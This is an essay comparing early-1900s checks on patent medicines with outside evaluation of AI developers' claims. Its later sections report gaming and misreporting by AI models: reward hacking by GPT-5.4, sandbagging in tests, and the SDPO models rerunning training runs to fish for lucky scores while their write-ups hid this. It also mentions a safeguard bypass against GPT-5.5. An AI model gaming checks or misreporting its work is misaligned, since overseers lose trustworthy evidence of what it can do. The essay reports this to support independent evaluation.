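# Independent checks on AI developers' capability and safety claims, and what the patent-medicine era shows about them

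## Why buyers of medicines and of AI rely on someone else's check

Independent verification, in which a body outside the seller checks the seller's claims, matters most where buyers cannot do the checking themselves. Americans faced that problem around 1900 with patent medicines, branded remedies that makers sold directly to the public, usually under a secret formula. Despite the name, few were patented. AI developers, the companies that train and release artificial intelligence models, now raise a related problem. They publish statements about what their models can do and how safe they are, and most people who depend on those statements must either trust them or find someone who can test them.

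### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper sees the colour of a cloth before paying for it, and learns the taste of canned peaches by eating them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but not whether the mechanic replaced an engine that only needed adjusting. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. One would expect this if surgeons sell fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them.

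With most goods, sellers stay honest because buyers who are cheated take their business elsewhere. But the economic historian Marc T. Law points out that buyers cannot do this if they never learn they were cheated. He counts the therapeutic merit of medicines among the qualities that buyers have to take on trust.

Peruna, the most prominent patent medicine in the United States in 1905, shows how a useless remedy could pass for a good one. *The Great American Fraud* (Adams, 1905), a series in the magazine Collier's, reported that it was roughly one part alcohol to three parts water, with seven drugs that together made up less than half of one per cent of the bottle. A bottle cost fifteen to eighteen cents to make and sold for a dollar. Peruna's owner, S. B. Hartman, advertised it for catarrh, an inflammation of the mucous membranes, and then classed most other diseases as catarrh too, calling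 pneumonia catarrh of the lungs and appendicitis catarrh of the appendix.

Most sick people recover no matter what they take. If ninety-five of every hundred buyers would have got well untreated, ninety-five can report a cure, and nobody has seen how the same hundred would have done without the medicine. The alcohol made the medicine seem to work, because the drinker soon felt an effect. The company got letters from people who had recovered, since, as Adams observed, the dead do not write testimonials. Hartman conceded much of this, telling Adams that no drug cures disease, with the possible exception of quinine for malaria, and that patients did well because they believed in Peruna and got some "gentle stimulation" from it. Opium played a similar role in the soothing syrups that parents gave to teething babies. It quieted the child, so the syrup seemed to have worked.

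*The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken, 2010) offers a model of why buyers kept trying medicines after repeated failures. A patient estimates the chance that the next medicine will work as 1/(k + f), where k is the patient's medical knowledge (1 means complete ignorance) and f is the number of failures the patient has seen. The patient will pay at most this chance multiplied by the value of a cure. If a cure is worth $500 and k is 1, the patient will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. The amount keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It is still about 17 cents after 3,000 failures, so a maker with low enough costs can still sell to the patient. Failure even enlarges the market, because patients who would have stopped buying once cured try another brand instead.

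The basic model leaves out natural recovery. Troesken then adds false signs of success: invented testimonials, new brand names that separated a product from earlier failures, and laxatives or stimulants whose effects patients mistook for improvement. The model shows that persistent buying could have been reasonable, but it does not measure what buyers believed. It does fit the industry's growth. Between 1810 and 1939, real spending per head on patent medicines grew 114-fold, while real GDP per head grew fivefold.

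### The medicine market around 1900

Adams expected Americans to spend about $75 million on patent medicines in 1905. Makers rarely sought patents, because an application meant revealing the ingredients and, as the magazine American Heritage explains, the formula became public property after seventeen years. Instead they registered trade marks, which the Patent Office granted without asking for the ingredients. No general federal law required makers to disclose them. Most labels listed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, and shops sold the remedies to anyone. Buyers could not tell from the wrapper whether a remedy was harmless or poisonous. Troesken quotes a summary, from about 1879, of chemists' analyses of 938 secret remedies, which found that 52 per cent had only harmless or inert ingredients and 22 per cent had violent or poisonous ones.

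Buyers got advertising, especially testimonials, instead of a formula. The Peruna company printed letters from thirty-six members of Congress, and Adams found nothing in twenty-one of them to indicate that the writer had ever tasted Peruna. A Chicago newspaper sent its own reporters to collect endorsements from local politicians because the agent for Paine's Celery Compound had made them a condition of buying a full-page advertisement. Editors who depended on such income seldom reported the harm a remedy had done.

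Leeson (2022), in *A Normal Market*, attributes the English patent-medicine trade of about 1750 to 1830 to mistaken medical ideas that buyers, makers and physicians shared, rather than to deception. The evidence was 720 advertisements for 323 medicines and the ingredients of more than 180. On this account, makers believed in their products and buyers knew as much as doctors did. This does not fit Peruna well, because Hartman did not believe what he told customers in his own book. Still, the argument matters for verifiers in any period, because an outside check can close the gap between what sellers and buyers know but cannot supply knowledge that nobody has yet.

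The main American events are below. The dates for the Collier's series come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and those from 1906 onwards come from Law.

- **October 1905 to February 1906:** Collier's publishes Adams's series. The American Medical Association, the physicians' professional body, has by then set up a council to examine medicines.
- **1906:** Congress passes the Pure Food and Drugs Act.
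- **1911:** In *United States v. Johnson*, the Supreme Court holds that the Act does not cover claims of curative effect.
- **1912:** The Sherley Amendment allows prosecution over such claims where the maker intended fraud.
- **1937:** Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid drug with a toxic solvent, kills more than 100 people.
- **1938:** The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it.
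- **1951:** The Humphrey-Durham Amendment sets the rule for which drugs need a prescription.
- **1962:** After the sedative thalidomide causes birth deformities in Europe, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments require proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe.

### What AI developers claim

*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Emilia Javorsky, compares frontier AI (the most capable current models) with the age of snake oil. The comparison is only partly apt, because the patent medicine Peruna cured nothing, while current AI models plainly do much of the work that developers advertise. A customer who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula finds out at once whether it runs. But ordinary use does not reveal other problems, such as a subtle flaw in a long computer program or a safeguard that stops casual users but not a skilled attacker.

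A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or cannot do, such as that it reaches a certain score on a test or that it could not guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Javorsky's examples are looser promises that AI will one day cure cancer or end poverty.

A safety claim is a statement that a risk is low or that a safeguard works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. If a developer had claimed just before such a test that its safeguards worked, it would have been wrong, and its customers could not have known.

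Developers also make claims about their own conduct, chiefly that they have kept their commitments. In 2024 the public learned that staff leaving OpenAI had risked losing their equity unless they agreed never to disparage the company. Its leaders apologised, promised to remove the provision and said they had never enforced it. That may well be true, but an outsider would need the company's contracts and internal records to confirm it.

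Many of these claims appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Others rest on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers can rarely tell from such public information the precise conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one. Developers may also keep a dangerous model for internal use, where no outsider can try it. And a model may perform below its real ability during a test, in which case even an honestly reported score is misleading.

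A legislator who has only the system card is no better able than a customer to check the developer's claims, because neither can question the staff or rerun the test under the original conditions. Market discipline is also weak, because a misused model may harm people who never bought it while its customers remain satisfied.

Leeson's warning applies here too. Hartman knew what was in his bottles, but AI developers do not fully understand the systems they build. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason internal testing falls short, and commercial pressure to release as the other. An outside verifier of AI therefore has to look for facts the company never knew as well as facts it has hidden.

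### What a working check needs

A verifier needs access to the product, a valid test, freedom to publish the result, and funding that does not depend on what the result is. A bad result must also have some consequence.

Getting access was the easy part of checking a medicine. Anyone with a dollar could buy a bottle of Peruna and hand it to a chemist, even if the formula was secret. Most frontier models, by contrast, run on computers that the developer controls. Outsiders can send questions and read the answers, but they cannot examine the model's inner workings or its training, and the developer can change the system at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

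A test is valid if it measures what the seller claims. Liquozone was nearly 99 per cent water, with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid, and its makers advertised it as a germ killer for everything from dandruff to cancer. They paid a young hospital physician in Chicago $25 to try it on bacteria in pure cultures. He certified that it had germicidal properties, but told the company's agent at the same time that it would be worthless as a medicine. The company sent Adams the certificate. A high score on an AI test can mislead in the same way if the test is very different from the real task.

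Sound results also have to reach the public. Chemists at New York City's health department found dangerous quantities of cocaine in several catarrh powders, but more than two years later the department had not published the analyses or even their general findings. Outside testers who want inside access to an AI company usually sign a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

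Even a published warning may change little. The Economical Drug Company, a cut-rate shop in Chicago, put up a window sign telling customers that patent medicines were worthless, and its salesmen repeated the message at the counter. The medicines still made up a third of its business, compared with about two-thirds at the average small drugstore. The campaign may have had some effect, though a cut-rate shop probably differed from its neighbours in other ways too. A bad finding has more effect when someone with authority acts on it. In August 1905 the federal Office of Indian Affairs concluded that people were using Peruna as an intoxicant and barred its licensed traders from selling it.

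The remaining part, money, is the hardest to assess from outside. A verifier has a reason to be agreeable if the seller chooses and pays it, or if it hopes for the seller's business next year. A verifier whose verdicts come to favour the interests of the companies it examines has been captured. Economists use the term mainly for regulation that an industry obtains for its own advantage, often to keep out competitors. Law cautions against inferring capture from producers' support for a rule, because an honest maker of a credence good also gains when buyers can tell its product from a fraud. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found that some producers did back the 1906 Act to disadvantage their rivals. Those producers could not shape the agency that enforced it, and did not benefit as they had expected.

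A financial tie is a reason to examine a verdict more closely, but it does not show that the verdict was biased. The head of a prominent Chicago laboratory wrote a report on Liquozone for a medical journal, in which he presented the $25 certificate as the hospital's own work. At about that time, his laboratory was also working for Liquozone's president. Adams discovered both facts but acknowledged that the error might have been just carelessness. He also described a trial in Rochester, New York, where eleven physicians, four of them members of the health department, swore they believed that Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey contained drugs that made it a genuine medicine. The state showed that it was sweetened whisky. The physicians were wrong, but Adams mentions no payment.

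To show that a checker has been captured, an investigator needs a wrong or softened verdict, a tie between the checker and an interested party, and some sign that the tie produced the verdict. Such a sign might be that the laboratory treats products more harshly when their makers are not its clients, or that its findings change after a client has read the draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has a possible conflict of interest, because several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from wider auditing. That is a reason to weigh its recommendations carefully, but the affiliations alone do not show that its account of current practice is wrong.

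## How the American Medical Association tested patent medicines

From 1905 the American Medical Association ran a testing scheme. Its chemists could buy a medicine, analyse it and publish the result without asking the maker. The Association had no legal power over drug sellers, but the FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* describes the scheme as a private, voluntary means of controlling a substantial part of the market.

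The American Medical Association divided the work between two branches. The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry mainly judged branded medicines that makers promoted to doctors to prescribe. The Propaganda Department ("propaganda" then meant little more than spreading information), later called the Bureau of Investigation, dealt with patent medicines, which makers sold straight to the public. Both branches used the Association's Chemical Laboratory and published in its weekly journal, so they are easy to confuse.

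### The Council and its rules

The Council started as an adviser on advertising. According to Fishbein's *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, the Association wanted its journal to advertise only medicines of known composition and established merit, and the editor needed help choosing them. The Association set up the laboratory to check the composition that makers claimed. It later began publishing *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, an annual book of the drugs the Council had accepted.

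*The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines, Vol. 2 of 2* (American Medical Association, 1922) lists the Council's ten rules for admission to the book. Rules 1 and 2 covered composition and identification, and rules 3 and 4 covered direct and indirect advertising. Rule 5 covered false claims about a drug's origin, and rule 6 covered unwarranted claims about what it could treat. The others covered poisonous substances, objectionable names, patents and trademarks, and "unscientific and useless articles".

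Creofos, a creosote mixture, broke four of these rules. One ingredient was a branded product of undisclosed composition (rule 1). The Council found the therapeutic claims grossly exaggerated (rule 6), and the name did not describe what was in the mixture (rule 8). The makers had also added hypophosphites, supposedly to stop the creosote decomposing, but there was no evidence that this worked (rule 10). A chemist could help with the first objection, but the others required someone to read the advertising and judge the evidence.

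A maker that wanted a drug in the book had to supply that evidence. *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, a 1953 account by the Council's secretary, Stormont, says that the maker had to convince the Council that every proposed claim was justified. The Council gave each product to a subcommittee or referee, who compared the label, the circulars and the evidence with the rules. Some makers could not produce evidence when the Council asked for it, and *The Propaganda for Reform* suggests that a few had not realised until then how weak their evidence was.

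Manufacturers could respond to an unfavorable report. The Council sent its findings on Naphey's Medicated Uterine Wafers to the company, which offered to remove the names of diseases from the package and shorten the product's name if the Council would accept the product. The Council refused because the new name still did not indicate the ingredients and because it considered routine use of such a complex mixture irrational. In another case, a second referee reviewed the manufacturer's reply to the first referee. One firm, when asked to support its statements, answered that the Council could only delete the product from the next edition if it was not satisfied.

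The journal published rejections, often with the full reasoning. Accepted drugs went into the book, and the Council could remove them later if the evidence or the advertising changed. Acceptance was valuable because the Association's journal and the journals of state medical societies took advertisements only for accepted products. Fishbein stresses that no manufacturer paid anything towards an examination. The Association paid for examinations with income from its publications, which included advertising by makers of accepted drugs.

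The Council had hoped that the large drug houses would change their products to fit the rules. Makers of new medicinal chemicals mostly supported the Council, because they could patent a real discovery and strict examination helped doctors tell it from an imitation. Firms that sold ordinary mixtures under trade names had no patent, but a trade name gave them a monopoly that never expired, and the profits could be enormous. Several old and well-known firms of this kind openly opposed the Council. Their salesmen kept persuading doctors to prescribe products it had rejected, and the Council conceded that the firms would have no business reason to stop until the whole profession backed it.

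### What the chemists found in six painkillers

In June 1905 the Council's committee on chemistry reported on six remedies. Makers represented some of them as chemical compounds, which suggested a distinct new drug. The committee's members bought sealed packages in several cities, on the open market. At least two chemists examined each product. Every specimen turned out to be a mixture, and the main ingredient in all of them was acetanilid, a synthetic drug for pain and fever that could be poisonous in large doses. The committee gave these approximate percentages for five of the six:

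| Product | Acetanilid | Sodium bicarbonate | Other ingredients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonol | 50 | 25 | Ammonium carbonate, 20 |
| Antikamnia | 68 | 20 | Caffeine, 5; citric acid, 5 |
| Orangeine | 43 | 18 | Caffeine, 10 |
| Phenalgin | 57 | 29 | Ammonium carbonate, 10 |
| Salacetin | 43 | 21 | Sodium salicylate, 20 |

For acetanilid, the committee reported the lowest figure that any of its analysts had obtained, so an error was likely to favour the maker. The committee also bought several packages of Phenalgin and found that some contained no ammonium carbonate, which a chemist with a single box could not have discovered. Harvey Wiley, the head of the federal Bureau of Chemistry, was one of the five men who signed the report.

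The finding showed that doctors who prescribed these products as new compounds had been giving patients a familiar drug, mixed largely with baking soda, without knowing the dose. The makers could not have prevented the discovery, but acceptance depended on their cooperation. Stormont says that useful drugs were sometimes missing from the book simply because nobody had submitted them.

Many of the Council's early reports exposed false statements about what medicines contained. *The Propaganda for Reform*, which covers 1917 to 1922, has fewer such reports and many more about unproved claims of cure. The Council may have frightened makers into describing their products correctly, but the Pure Food and Drugs Act had also made false statements about ingredients illegal, so the Council does not deserve all the credit.

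### Arthur Cramp and the Bureau of Investigation

Arthur J. Cramp, a physician, ran the Association's work on patent medicines until 1935. Accounts differ on when that work began. *The Century-Long Fight Against American Quackery* (Blaskiewicz, 2016) says Cramp joined a newly formed department in 1914. SNAC's *American Medical Association. Dept. of Investigation*, an entry in an online directory of archives, is the stronger source because it draws on descriptions of the department's own records. It says the work started soon after Cramp joined the staff in 1906, but the Association did not formally organise the department until 1913. The department became the Bureau of Investigation in 1925. The earlier start fits a 1910 investigation described in *Arthur J. Cramp the Quackbuster Who Professionalized American Medicine*, in which Cramp looked into a man named Van Bysterveld, who offered to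 find the cause of people's aches from urine they sent him by post.

Much of the department's work was answering letters. In *The Work of the Bureau of Investigation*, written in the 1930s, Cramp recalls that the public rarely sent inquiries twenty-five years earlier. By the time he wrote, thousands arrived every year, many of them forwarded by government offices. When someone asked Chicago's health department about an advertised cure, it would reply that it could not answer and pass the letter to Cramp. State boards of health and federal offices did the same. Advertising managers asked whether they should print particular advertisements, and the Better Business Bureaus, which businesses had set up to promote honest advertising, were in regular contact.

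Cramp thought that the state should in theory do this work, but that politics made it nearly impossible for health agencies to tell unpleasant truths about large commercial interests. He had an interest in saying so, since the argument justified his department. But his complaint fits the New York City health department, which had kept quiet about the cocaine in catarrh powders.

To answer the letters, Cramp built files on products and the people behind them. He used laboratory analyses, technical journals, health board reports, and Post Office orders barring frauds from the mail. Doctors also sent in material, and Blaskiewicz, who has worked in the files, notes that they could do so freely because few rules then restricted sharing patients' information.

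Some investigations required only a sample bought by mail. In 1915 the entertainment paper Billboard carried an advertisement promising sellers of an electric belt a profit of at least 500 per cent, although the paper had declared that it printed no swindling medical advertisements. The department sent the company fifteen cents for a sample. The American Medical Association's *Mechanical Nostrums and Quackery of the Drugless Type* (1923) describes the belt as strips of red and yellow cotton around small pieces of copper and zinc, with blotting paper between them. The price printed on the box was $2.50, but the company sold the belts to travelling showmen for $1.10 a dozen.

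Other claims could be checked by writing to whoever they named. The makers of the Brooks Rupture Appliance, a truss for hernias, claimed that the War Department had reported it satisfactory in every case. The department asked the Surgeon-General of the Army, who replied that the statement was false and that, in his opinion, the device had no merit as a cure. The company's form letters bore the signature of C. E. Brooks, the truss's inventor and the company's secretary, who had been dead for years.

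*Ads and Labels From Early 20th-Century Health Fraud Promotions* (Dushman, 2018) reports that chemists analysed Oak Balm, a treatment for women's ailments, and found boric acid, alum and cocoa butter but nothing from an oak. But the department never tested a tablet called Normalettes, apparently because it was little advertised outside Southern California and few people asked about it. The department's files therefore tended to cover products that worried the public, and a dangerous product with a small market could escape attention.

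Cramp published his findings each week in the journal and reprinted them in cheap pamphlets on subjects such as cancer cures and cosmetics. More than two million pamphlets were distributed. There were also posters for county fairs and slides for lectures. The same material was collected in *Nostrums and Quackery*, which first appeared late in 1911, with a second volume of some 800 pages in 1921. *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* lists a third and last volume, published in 1936, with an index of 1,500 remedies.

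The 1923 pamphlet calls the department's functions "wholly educational" and not punitive. Cramp could not fine anyone or take a product off the shelves, but he alerted officials to schemes that seemed illegal, and Blaskiewicz would be surprised if any legal action against a quack went ahead without Cramp or his files. Dushman describes a sting operation in Albany, New York, around 1934 that involved the Association and ended in the arrest of a travelling lecturer on sex for talking about birth control.

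### The libel suits

Publishing a company's name alongside the word "fraud" brought lawsuits. Cramp counted many suits, seeking many millions of dollars in total, but only two had reached trial in more than twenty-five years.

The first concerned Wine of Cardui, a tonic for menstrual and other women's complaints. The Quack Doctor's *Wine of Cardui* reproduces an 1897 advertisement that describes it as a harmless bitter wine "without intoxicating qualities", though it was 19 per cent alcohol. The Association's journal had called the product a vicious fraud and said the business behind it was built on deceit. The Patten family, which owned the Chattanooga Medicine Company, sued. WMJ's *Patten vs the AMA* (1916), an editorial in Wisconsin's medical journal, said the Pattens were claiming $300,000 in damages and that their defeat might end the patent-medicine trade.

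The trial in Chicago lasted three months. John A. Patten fell ill during an adjournment in April 1916 and died after an operation. His death ended his personal suit, but a $100,000 claim he and his brother had brought as partners continued. After a week's deliberation, the jury found for the company and awarded it one cent.

Both sides called this a victory. A newspaper notice headed *Cardui Wins Suit* said that a jury had recognised the tonic's merit after hearing nearly four million words of evidence. Cramp emphasised that the company had to pay its own costs. The Chicago Herald concluded that the jury thought the Association was wrong, but not wrong enough to hurt. The verdict is hard to use as a ruling on the medicine because the jury gave no reasons. The jury did find that the Association had libelled the company, which Cramp plays down in his account.

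In Cramp's other case, a man with a supposed cancer cure sued the Association for calling him a quack, and the jury decided that the word was justified. Cramp does not name the man, but the details match Norman Baker, an Iowa broadcaster. According to SNAC, Baker sued for $500,000 in 1931 and lost in a federal court the next year.

The most famous plaintiff was John R. Brinkley, who implanted pieces of goat testicle in men as a treatment for impotence and infertility. He advertised over his own radio station in Kansas and later over one just across the Mexican border. Brinkley sued Morris Fishbein, the editor of the Association's journal, in 1930 and dropped the case in 1934. He sued again, and Fishbein won at trial in 1939.

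These three trials cost the Association and its editor one cent in damages. Their legal expenses must have been far greater, since the Cardui case alone kept lawyers, doctors and chemists in court for months. An organisation with a profitable weekly journal could afford that, but the same suits might have silenced a small laboratory or a single chemist, even if everything they published was true.

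### What an analysis could not settle

An assay, or chemical analysis, shows what a medicine contains but not whether it cures anyone. The Council could sometimes judge whether a medicine would work by calculating how much of an ingredient each dose contained. It measured the acid in Lactopeptine, a digestive powder, and concluded that the recommended dose held too little to have any appreciable effect on the body. This reasoning works only when doctors already know how much of an ingredient is needed.

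The Council sometimes examined a drug's action instead of its ingredients. Several firms sold preparations of secretin, a hormone involved in digestion, and textbooks had begun to recommend them. The Council asked A. J. Carlson, a professor at the University of Chicago, to investigate. His group found no secretin in the commercial products. It also found that real secretin had no effect when given by mouth, or even when enormous doses were put directly into the intestine. The second result mattered more because it meant that a product that did contain secretin would also have failed. Carlson's group then asked doctors who had seen patients improve on secretin how they knew that the drug was responsible.

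The Association also reprinted a Post Office investigation of the Cartilage Company, which sold an apparatus of straps and pulleys that it guaranteed would add two to five inches to a buyer's height. An inspector wrote to 700 purchasers. Of the 186 who answered, 171 reported no benefit and 15 reported some. Only three of the 15 were over 25, the age by which the government's experts said people have stopped growing naturally. The official who heard the case had his own height measured twice, and the results differed by almost two inches. Only about a quarter of the purchasers answered, so the exact proportions are doubtful, but natural growth and bad measurement could account for nearly all the reported successes.

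Investigations of this kind took far more work than an assay, so the Council could not carry one out for every product. It usually asked the maker for proof and rejected the drug if the proof was poor. That was a sensible way to decide what doctors should prescribe, but a rejected drug was not necessarily useless. A small firm with a good drug and no money for research would have struggled to get it accepted.

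### Doctors as judges of their competitors

The Association's members sold medical care, the main alternative to patent medicines. The 1897 advertisement for Wine of Cardui was aimed at women who would rather endure pain than consult a physician, so a woman whom Cramp persuaded not to buy the tonic might well see a doctor instead. Unorthodox healers and medicine sellers said the doctors were simply protecting their trade.

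Fishbein answered that the Association aimed to educate the public, not to persecute anyone, and that it charged neither makers nor inquirers. The Wisconsin editorial addressed the accusation directly, calling it too absurd to notice. It argued that doctors lost nothing to patent medicines because the patients eventually came to a doctor, unless they died first.

That argument is weak, because someone who recovered naturally after a bottle of tonic had no reason to visit a doctor. The Council's history is a better defence against the charge that it cared only about driving out rivals. Its first targets were mostly medicines that doctors themselves prescribed, and its reports embarrassed the Association's own members as well as the manufacturers.

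The charge is also weaker for some findings than for others. A doctor's financial interest cannot change how much acetanilid a powder contains, and any chemist who doubted the figure could buy a box and repeat the analysis. Verdicts on rival practitioners depended much more on the Association's own judgement. SNAC lists files on osteopathy and chiropractic, two competing schools of treatment, in the same records as the files on Baker and Brinkley. The Association opposed osteopathy until the 1960s, and outsiders had no simple way to check whether that opposition came from the evidence or from competition for patients.

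## How outsiders test AI developers' claims

Claims about AI, like claims about medicines, differ in how hard they are to check. An outsider can check some in minutes on a laptop, while others may take months of work inside the company and still leave doubt.

### From proofs to claims that a danger is absent

The easiest claim to check is a mathematical proof written as computer code. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, rejects the code if any step does not follow from the ones before. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code of this kind, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician has to read the others.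 Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Checking a model's proof can confirm the theorem, but not how good the model is at mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If so, the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. An outsider would need the failed attempts or access to the model to confirm that figure.

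A benchmark score, the result of a fixed set of test questions, is harder to check. The score means little if the questions were in the model's training data, and two scores are comparable only if both models were tested under the same conditions. Many benchmarks also have faults. The research group Epoch AI has begun reviewing them, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results for eight in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to grade the other four.

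Chatbot Arena shows how unequal conditions can distort a ranking. Visitors to the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Every score is partly luck, so the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors followed a bell curve, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

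Developers also received very different amounts of data from the site. The study estimated that Google got 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) shared 29.7 per cent. A developer can use this data to train a model for the kind of question Arena visitors ask. The site's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others. But an open invitation still favours developers with the resources to enter more versions.

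The hardest claim to test is that a danger is absent, for example that nobody can get past a model's safeguards. One successful attack refutes such a claim, while failed attacks support it only weakly, even in the ideal case where each attempt is independent. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 300 failures, the true success rate could plausibly be 1 in 100, and an attacker who tried 500 times at that rate would almost certainly get through.

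Testers, like real attackers, vary in skill, which affects what they find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. They found a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built software to apply it repeatedly. A less skilled team might have found nothing and reported that the safeguards held. Anthropic acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that its own audits have a similar limitation. One model may fail less often than another because the testers did not find the situation most likely to make it fail.

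### The organisations that do the testing

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models for anyone to download. METR takes no payment for the work, but it accepts access and free use of models.

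Apollo Research tests whether models are deceptive, including whether they hide what they can do. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and tracks how fast models are improving. Transluce, another non-profit, builds automated tools for finding unexpected behaviour. It also investigates incidents. Its *Research* page includes a September 2026 report on AI agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites.

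The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. The British institute uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish.

### The steps of an evaluation

METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed a lot during the evaluation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person.

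An evaluator first needs access to the model. It might have only the service that any customer can buy, or it might get an early version of the model and records that customers never see. OpenAI says that, in evaluations since GPT-5, it has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning traces, which are the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Without these traces, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model could not do a task or deliberately did it badly.

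The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A modern model works inside a harness, software that supplies its tools, tracks earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. A poor harness can make a capable model fail. The amount of computing matters too. On the British institute's cyber ranges, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest allowance, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

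METR uses the same tasks and a small set of standard harnesses for all the models in a batch, which makes their results comparable. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

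For GPT-5.4, the first estimate of h was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successful runs the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. After METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If b is 1, the model's predicted chance of completing a 12-hour task drops from 52 to 33 per cent. An outsider with only the automatic scores would have overestimated h by a factor of about two.

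In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The developer can usually comment on a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Confidential material makes this difficult. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator that uses only public access can publish what it likes, but it has less information.

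### Can a model invent a training method?

Several leading developers say they are building automated AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the gains from their methods with SDPO's.

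On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, each model reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Meta got the same advantage from its 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work their methods drew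 on.

Epoch released the results in October 2026, by which time newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. A test built on a recent discovery stops measuring invention once the discovery is in models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. The results still showed that the newer models could not fully reproduce the technique, even though they had probably been trained on the paper.

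The test used one target technique and one research budget, so it cannot establish the most that these models could do. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast. The evidence about the write-ups is more solid, because the reviewers could compare them with the full record of what the models had done. A company that relied on its models' own write-ups would have passed on the exaggeration without knowing it.

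### Where the comparison with a chemist's assay breaks down

Chemists could test a patent medicine without its maker's permission. Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent in AI, which is why METR could test DeepSeek's models without asking. But open-weight models are not the most capable. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart rate the best of them as equal to the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

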